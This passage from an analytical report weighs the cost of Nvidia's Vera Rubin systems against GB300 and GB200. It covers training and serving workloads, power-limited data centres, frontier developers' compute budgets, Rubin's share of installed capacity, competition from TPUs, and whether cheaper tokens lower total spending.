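| DeepSeek-V3 pretraining | 1.94x | −22% | −9% |
| Pretraining of two smaller models | 1.6x | −5% | +10% |
| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 1.5x | about 0 | +18% |
| Qwen3.5 reinforcement learning | 1.4x | +8% | +26% |

A lab that spends $100 million on pretraining with GB300 could expect to spend about $78 million with Rubin, if its model behaves like DeepSeek-V3. On the current evidence, GB300 is cheaper for reinforcement learning.

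These savings hold only if both clusters lose the same share of their time to faults. If a new Rubin cluster lost 10% more of the month than a GB300 cluster, the 22% saving would shrink to 13%.

### When power is the limit

Some operators have enough money but can't get more electricity. Quilici and colleagues write that frontier labs consider performance per dollar but find power the hardest constraint to escape. If a site has 100 MW and no prospect of more, its revenue depends on how many tokens it produces per megawatt. Nvidia says throughput per megawatt determines revenue and cost per token determines profit margin.

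The power needed for each GPU has grown with every generation.

| Power per GPU | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maximum | 1.2 kW | 1.4 kW | 2.3 kW |
| Rack power divided by 72 | not given | 1.8 to 1.9 kW | 3.1 to 3.5 kW |
| Whole site, implied by SemiAnalysis's results | about 2.1 kW | about 2.4 kW | about 3.4 kW |

The whole-site figures are the relevant ones for a power-limited buyer, but they are uncertain. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that 100 MW would run about 29,000 Rubin GPUs, and Bernstein's estimates imply about 26,000. Nvidia's own plan for a data center of that size has 40,000.

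With 100 MW, an operator could run about 42,000 GB300 GPUs for $98,000 an hour or 29,000 Rubin GPUs for $105,000. For chat, the Rubin site would produce twice as many tokens. Suppose the GB300 site sells its tokens for $150,000 an hour and makes a profit of $52,000. If the operator can sell twice as many at the same price per token, the Rubin site brings in $300,000 an hour and makes $195,000. Profit nearly quadruples, although the cost per token falls by less than half.

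This makes Rubin attractive to anyone filling a new site. Nishball and colleagues estimated almost the same capital cost per watt for both systems, $37.40 for GB300 and $38.10 for Rubin. Bernstein estimates a larger increase, from $40.5 billion to $47.3 billion per gigawatt. Even on Bernstein's figures, Rubin needs to produce only about 17% more per megawatt to justify the extra capital.

For a new purchase, power-limited and budget-limited buyers will usually make the same choice between Rubin and GB300, because the power ratio (1.4) and the price ratio (1.51) are close. They would disagree mainly about jobs with a speed-up between 1.4 and 1.51. Whether power or budget is the limit matters more when an operator considers replacing racks it already owns.

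A GB300 rack that the operator has already paid for costs about $0.50 per GPU-hour in space and power. A Rubin GPU at $3.51 per hour would have to be seven times as fast to beat that on cost, so an owner with a limited budget is better off keeping the old rack, ignoring its resale value. An owner with spare power can add Rubin racks next to it. But at the 100 MW site, which has no spare power, replacing GB300 with Rubin would bring in an extra $150,000 an hour for about $80,000 an hour in new hardware, so that operator is better off replacing racks even if they still work.

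Power-limited and budget-limited buyers may also run the same GPU differently. Chu and colleagues report that several large cloud companies and labs have limited their GPUs' power to get more work from each watt. A power-limited site could fit 20% more Rubin GPUs at the 1,800 W setting than at 2,300 W. If each GPU ran 8% slower at the lower setting, the site would still produce about 10% more in total. A budget-limited buyer would choose the higher setting to get more from each GPU, since hardware makes up most of the cost.

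### Working out the saving for a particular workload

1. Record the speed each user gets, the context length and the wait for the first token. Averages hide the expensive requests. In Quilici and colleagues' tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens, but one in ten had more than 272,000 and one in a hundred had more than 675,000.

2. Find the cheapest Blackwell system at that speed, with current software. At 50 tokens per second per user on Kimi K3, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* lists GB300 at $0.038 per million tokens and GB200 at $0.114. Sometimes an eight-GPU server is cheaper than either rack. For DeepSeek V4 Pro with 8,000-token inputs at 200 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis lists $5.92 for GB200 and $1.41 for the eight-GPU B300. If Rubin did the job for $0.59, it would be ten times cheaper than GB200 but only 2.4 times cheaper than the B300 server.

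3. Read Rubin's lead at that speed from a test with similar context lengths, and check that both sides count tokens and GPUs in the same way. The few cents per million in SemiAnalysis's coding-agent results are for all tokens, including input that the system reads from its cache. SemiAnalysis's dashboard also counts only the prefill or only the decode GPUs when they are separate, which makes those systems look cheaper than they are.

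4. If the lead is per megawatt, multiply it by the power ratio to get the speed-up per GPU. Then divide by the price ratio, using actual quotes for both systems. A service that runs at several speeds should do this for each one and add up the costs.

5. Repeat the calculation with different shares of busy hours. A faster rack needs more users to fill it, so the new system may be idle more often than the old one.

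Suppose a chat service rents GB300 GPUs at $3.50 an hour and gives each user 80 tokens per second. At that speed, Rubin produces about 2x as many tokens per megawatt, or 2.8x as many per GPU. If Rubin rents for $8.00 an hour, 2.3 times as much, the cost per token falls by 18%. But if the GB300 GPUs are busy 90% of the time and the Rubin GPUs only 70%, tokens on Rubin cost 5% more. At the floor rent of $4.92, Rubin would still save 35% with the same idle time.

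## What the gains mean for frontier developers' spending and for the prices users pay

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). How much Vera Rubin could save OpenAI depends on how that spending is split between training and serving, because the chip's gains differ so much between the two.

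### How developers divide their compute

Developers spend much of their research and development (R&D) compute on work other than the final training runs that produce released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the cost of these runs at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January. They based their estimates on each model's training compute, assuming 15% to 35% utilisation in pretraining and $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. For OpenAI in 2024, the figure was 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. OpenAI spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models it never released.

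OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on serving in 2024, about a quarter of its compute spending, according to Epoch AI. In 2025, serving's share was about half. If final training runs were still a tenth of R&D compute spending that year, OpenAI spent roughly 5% of its compute budget on final training runs, 45% on experiments and other R&D, and 50% on serving.

The table applies these shares to the $50 billion and shows what OpenAI would save if all the work moved from GB300 to Rubin. The low case uses Morgan Stanley's rack prices and the MLPerf results. The middle case uses SemiAnalysis's hourly costs and assumes ordinary chat speeds. The high case assumes that every experiment gains as much as DeepSeek-V3 pretraining did and that every user gets 300 tokens per second. The saving is zero where Rubin would cost more than GB300, because OpenAI would stay on GB300.

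| Part of the bill | Share | Cost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 5% | $2.5bn | 9% | 22% | 22% |
| Experiments and other R&D | 45% | $22.5bn | 0% | 5% | 22% |
| Serving | 50% | $25bn | 12% | 46% | 80% |
| Whole bill | 100% | $50bn | 6% | 26% | 51% |

Nvidia's claimed "4x fewer GPUs" would do little to reduce OpenAI's total bill. Taken at face value, the claim implies roughly halving the cost of a final training run compared with GB200, which is about 2.5% of the bill. Lower serving costs would save far more, but those savings are limited too. If serving became free and all R&D cost 22% less, the bill would fall by only 61%.

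The shares combine figures from two years and rely largely on one company's data. With MiniMax's ratio, final runs would be 11% of the bill instead of 5%, which would change the totals by at most about a percentage point. The saving on experiments is a bigger uncertainty. Denain and Wu point out that experiments keep GPUs less busy than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. A faster GPU doesn't shorten an engineer's debugging session, and each hour it sits idle costs more.

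### Rubin's share of installed capacity

No large developer can move all its work to Rubin yet. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia sold $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That matched Nvidia's August forecast. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) puts total data center revenue at $107.6 billion, so more than 80% of that revenue came from other products, mostly Blackwell.

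A rough estimate of Rubin's share of the world's AI chips takes four steps:

1. At Morgan Stanley's $7.8 million per rack, $20 billion buys about 2,560 racks, or 185,000 GPUs. The true number may be higher, since part of a rack's price goes to other suppliers.
2. At 8 bits a Rubin GPU has nearly nine times the compute of an H100, so these GPUs equal about 1.6 million H100s.
3. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's growth estimates range from 2.6x over a recent year to 3.3x a year since 2022, which gives 39 to 50 million by the end of 2026.
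4. Nvidia expects about $130 billion of revenue in the quarter to January. If Rubin is 20% to 40% of that and two-thirds of it ships by 31 December, the total reaches 3.0 to 4.4 million H100-equivalents.

Rubin would then make up 6% to 11% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026. Its share of the computing done would be lower, because a delivered rack takes time to install and test.

EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* gives a much higher number, reporting that the brokerage Nomura expects 1.63 million Rubin-family units in 2026, after cutting its estimate by 19%. At $108,000 per GPU (the rack price divided by 72), selling that many in finished racks would bring in about $177 billion, more than Nvidia's Rubin sales to October and its entire forecast for the following quarter combined. Nomura is therefore probably counting chips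 at an earlier stage of production. Many of them will not reach data centers until 2027.

Suppliers saw the same delay. In August, *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain* (Lee, 2026) described Taiwanese server makers relying on Blackwell racks and on custom chips for Google and AWS until Rubin reached volume production. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) mentions a possible lull between chip generations as one explanation for signs of slower growth in new computing capacity.

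Older chips also stay in use. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Nvidia had sold 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 GPUs by the end of 2025. Together, that is about 18 times the estimated number of Rubin GPUs sold by October 2026. Owners have little reason to retire racks they have already paid for unless they run out of power. If a developer does a tenth of its work on Rubin, the middle case's 26% saving reduces its total bill by less than 3%.

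### Inference capacity grows faster than arithmetic

A count of H100-equivalents by 8-bit arithmetic is a poor guide to how many tokens the chips can serve. Epoch AI's index of inference performance also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's Jason Li used it in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6x in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6x. Agent capacity per unit of 8-bit compute therefore grew about 1.8x. Rubin had barely started shipping, so the gain came from earlier chips.

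Rubin may not repeat that jump. It has 3.5 times the 8-bit compute of GB300 but only 2.4 times the memory bandwidth and 1.7 times the link bandwidth, so specifications alone would give it a smaller lead on such an index than on arithmetic. Nvidia's agent tests show a much larger lead, but the results depend on how well Nvidia set up the GB300 systems.

In May, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens all those Blackwell GPUs could produce if they ran Kimi K2.6 at 35 or more tokens per second per user. It modeled the time for each batch as the longer of the arithmetic time and the memory-read time, then fitted this timing model to 111 benchmark runs. In the best fit, the GPUs reached 65% of peak compute and 30% of peak memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 ms per step, close to the 4 ms in the toy model. The bandwidth figure includes time lost to traffic between GPUs.

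The last column divides SemiAnalysis's ownership costs for these GPUs, about $7 million an hour in total, by Epoch AI's token counts.

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second, all GB200 and GB300 | Hardware cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | $0.10 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | $0.33 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | $3.90 |

Increasing the input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens raises the cost 40-fold, more than any gain from Rubin that outsiders have measured. The increase is smaller for agents whose earlier input is still in the cache. Even so, a developer's cost per answer can rise when its users switch from chat to long agent sessions, even as its cost for any given workload falls.

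### Who keeps the saving

Nvidia takes the first share of the gains through the price of the rack. Morgan Stanley estimates that a Rubin rack costs nearly twice as much as a GB300 rack. Part of the increase pays for more expensive memory, but Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% last quarter, so production costs take up only about a quarter of its revenue. Nvidia has room to cut its prices and, for some customers, to raise them. At chat speeds, the owner's cost for a Rubin GPU-hour could rise from $3.57 to $6.61 before GB300 became equally cost-effective. For DeepSeek-V3 pretraining, the limit is about $4.60. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the fiscal year that starts in early 2027.

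Cloud companies and developers divide what is left. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so their saving depends on rent. One hour of chat serving on a Rubin GPU replaces 2.8 hours on a GB300 GPU. Those 2.8 hours cost the developer $9.80 at a rent of $3.50, and cost the cloud company $6.61. Doing the same work on Rubin costs the cloud company $3.57, so there is $3.04 to share. The rent decides who gets it:

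| Rent for a Rubin GPU-hour | Developer's saving | Change in cloud company's profit |
|---|---|---|
| $4.92 (SemiAnalysis's floor) | $4.88 | −$1.84 |
| $8.00 | $1.80 | +$1.24 |
| $12.25 (SemiAnalysis's ceiling) | −$2.45 | +$5.49 |

The developer and the cloud company both gain at any rent between about $6.80 and $9.80. At the bottom of that range, the cloud company earns less for this amount of work, but it needs fewer GPUs and still makes its usual return on its investment. Where the rent falls in the range depends on how scarce GPUs are. When they are short, a developer can't credibly threaten to rent elsewhere, so the cloud company can charge close to what the chip is worth.

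### How far competing chips limit Nvidia's prices

Google's TPUs, its own AI chips, are the clearest limit on what Nvidia can charge. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Oracle as TPU customers, so some of the largest buyers of Nvidia's GPUs already have an alternative. Google's supply is also large. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, its partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in Broadcom's third fiscal quarter, with the combined compute of 2 million H100s. That is more than the estimate above for Rubin's first quarter.

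Shan and colleagues tested Google's current TPU, the TPUv7, on AgentX's recorded coding sessions. On Kimi K3, it was competitive with the GB300 rack in tokens per dollar and delivered 1.15 to 2.5 times as many as AMD's MI355X, Nvidia's eight-GPU servers and the GB200. On Qwen3.5, the TPU running at 8 bits delivered 1.64 times as many tokens per dollar as the first 4-bit GB300 entry that Nvidia submitted in reply to Google's result. On GLM-5.2, Nvidia's 4-bit entries beat the TPU, though with some loss of accuracy.

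On DeepSeek R1 at chat speeds, Rubin's measured cost advantage over GB300 was 1.85 times. If the advantage were the same on Qwen3.5, Rubin would beat the TPUv7 on cost by about 13%. If Rubin's hourly cost rose by more than that, the TPU would be cheaper. This estimate combines two different tests, and Rubin's lead in long agent sessions is probably larger, but it suggests that Nvidia can't price Rubin only against its own older racks.

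AMD's MI455X competes directly with Rubin, and competition from AMD had already pushed Nvidia to raise Rubin's memory target. The November comparison used the older MI355X, so it doesn't show how much pressure the MI455X puts on prices. OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, is now on SemiAnalysis's benchmark as well. A developer can use its own chip as leverage in price negotiations even if the chip serves only part of its traffic.

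### What reaches users

The API prices that developers charge other companies per token are only loosely related to hardware costs. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers may use up to $300 of tokens a day. It calculates that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, which works out to $60 and $12 per million output tokens, apparently including the accompanying input. With 25,000 input tokens per 1,000 output tokens, the hardware for a Kimi-sized model costs about $0.33 per million output tokens, or about 3% of the Kimi price.

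Hardware's real share of the price must be higher, because no provider keeps every GPU busy at the best batch size. But even if hardware cost five times as much as estimated, it would be 14% of the price, with the remainder covering R&D, staff, other overheads and profit. Halving that hardware cost would justify a price cut of 7%. Larger cuts have to come from competition between developers, and a user who can switch from Opus to Kimi saves 80% without any new chip.

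The price of a given level of AI ability is already falling much faster than better hardware alone would allow. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a performance milestone has dropped by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the milestone. Rubin's 1.85x gain over GB300 would account for only a small part of even the slowest decline. Most of the decline comes from smaller models that match last year's large ones and from better serving software.

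Rubin could make a visible difference to the price of fast modes. Anthropic charges up to six times its standard price for fast mode, which is close to the toy model's result that tripling the speed on GB200 costs five times as much per token. Tripling the speed by moving to Rubin costs at most twice as much per token. If competing developers have enough Rubin racks, the premium should shrink. If it stays at six times the standard price, the developers or their cloud companies are keeping the saving.

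A shortage of compute may delay any price cut. Epoch AI expects such a shortage to raise the price of frontier models for those willing to pay, while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper ones. Those users would still get better models over time, because small models improve quickly.

### Whether cheaper tokens lower the total bill

When tokens get cheaper, any workload of fixed size and quality costs less to run. For example, a company that summarises a million documents every month pays less, since each document costs less to process and a new chip doesn't change how many documents it has.

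The opposing view is that cheaper tokens increase usage so much that total spending rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) applies the term to AI and notes that the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on capital projects this year, but that this would not buy enough compute to meet demand.

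Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You. OpenAI's spending is growing about 3x a year. OpenAI has used more efficient chips to expand its compute rather than to limit its power use. During 2025, its compute grew about 4.5x while its power capacity grew 3.2x, so it got about 1.4 times as much compute per watt.

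Demand for tokens appears to be growing faster than the capacity to serve them. Epoch AI puts the growth in demand at around 10x a year, based on totals for Google and for all providers, and the growth in capacity at 3.4x. At 10x a year, doubling the output of every installed chip overnight would cover less than four months of growth. The totals are imperfect because they combine tokens from small and large models and count input as well as output. Epoch AI also estimates the level of demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. This is weaker evidence than the growth rate because the upper end assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily would use as much as Apple's maximum allowance.

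None of this proves the Jevons mechanism. Models became much more capable over the same period, and people would have used them more even at constant prices. Agents also use many more tokens per request. A proper test would compare similar users who faced different prices for the same model, which isn't possible with totals. The forecast of rising spending looks right, but cheaper chips may be a minor cause.

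Developers can always find a use for spare compute in R&D. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. If Rubin cuts the cost of pretraining by 22%, a run with five times the compute would still cost 3.9 times as much. Growth in the largest runs has slowed recently, but Epoch AI notes that developers have kept adding infrastructure, which leaves room for much larger runs. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

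Developers can also expand without waiting for new chips. OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A developer with growing revenue can outbid other users for the rest, including old Blackwell racks.

Tokens at a fixed level of ability became at least nine times cheaper each year, so serving ten times as many should have cost almost the same. Spending instead tripled or quadrupled, partly because of R&D but also because many users spent the savings on better models and longer sessions. A forecast of a developer's 2027 bill should therefore start with how much its workload will grow and which models its users will choose, then apply Rubin's savings only to the work that runs on it.
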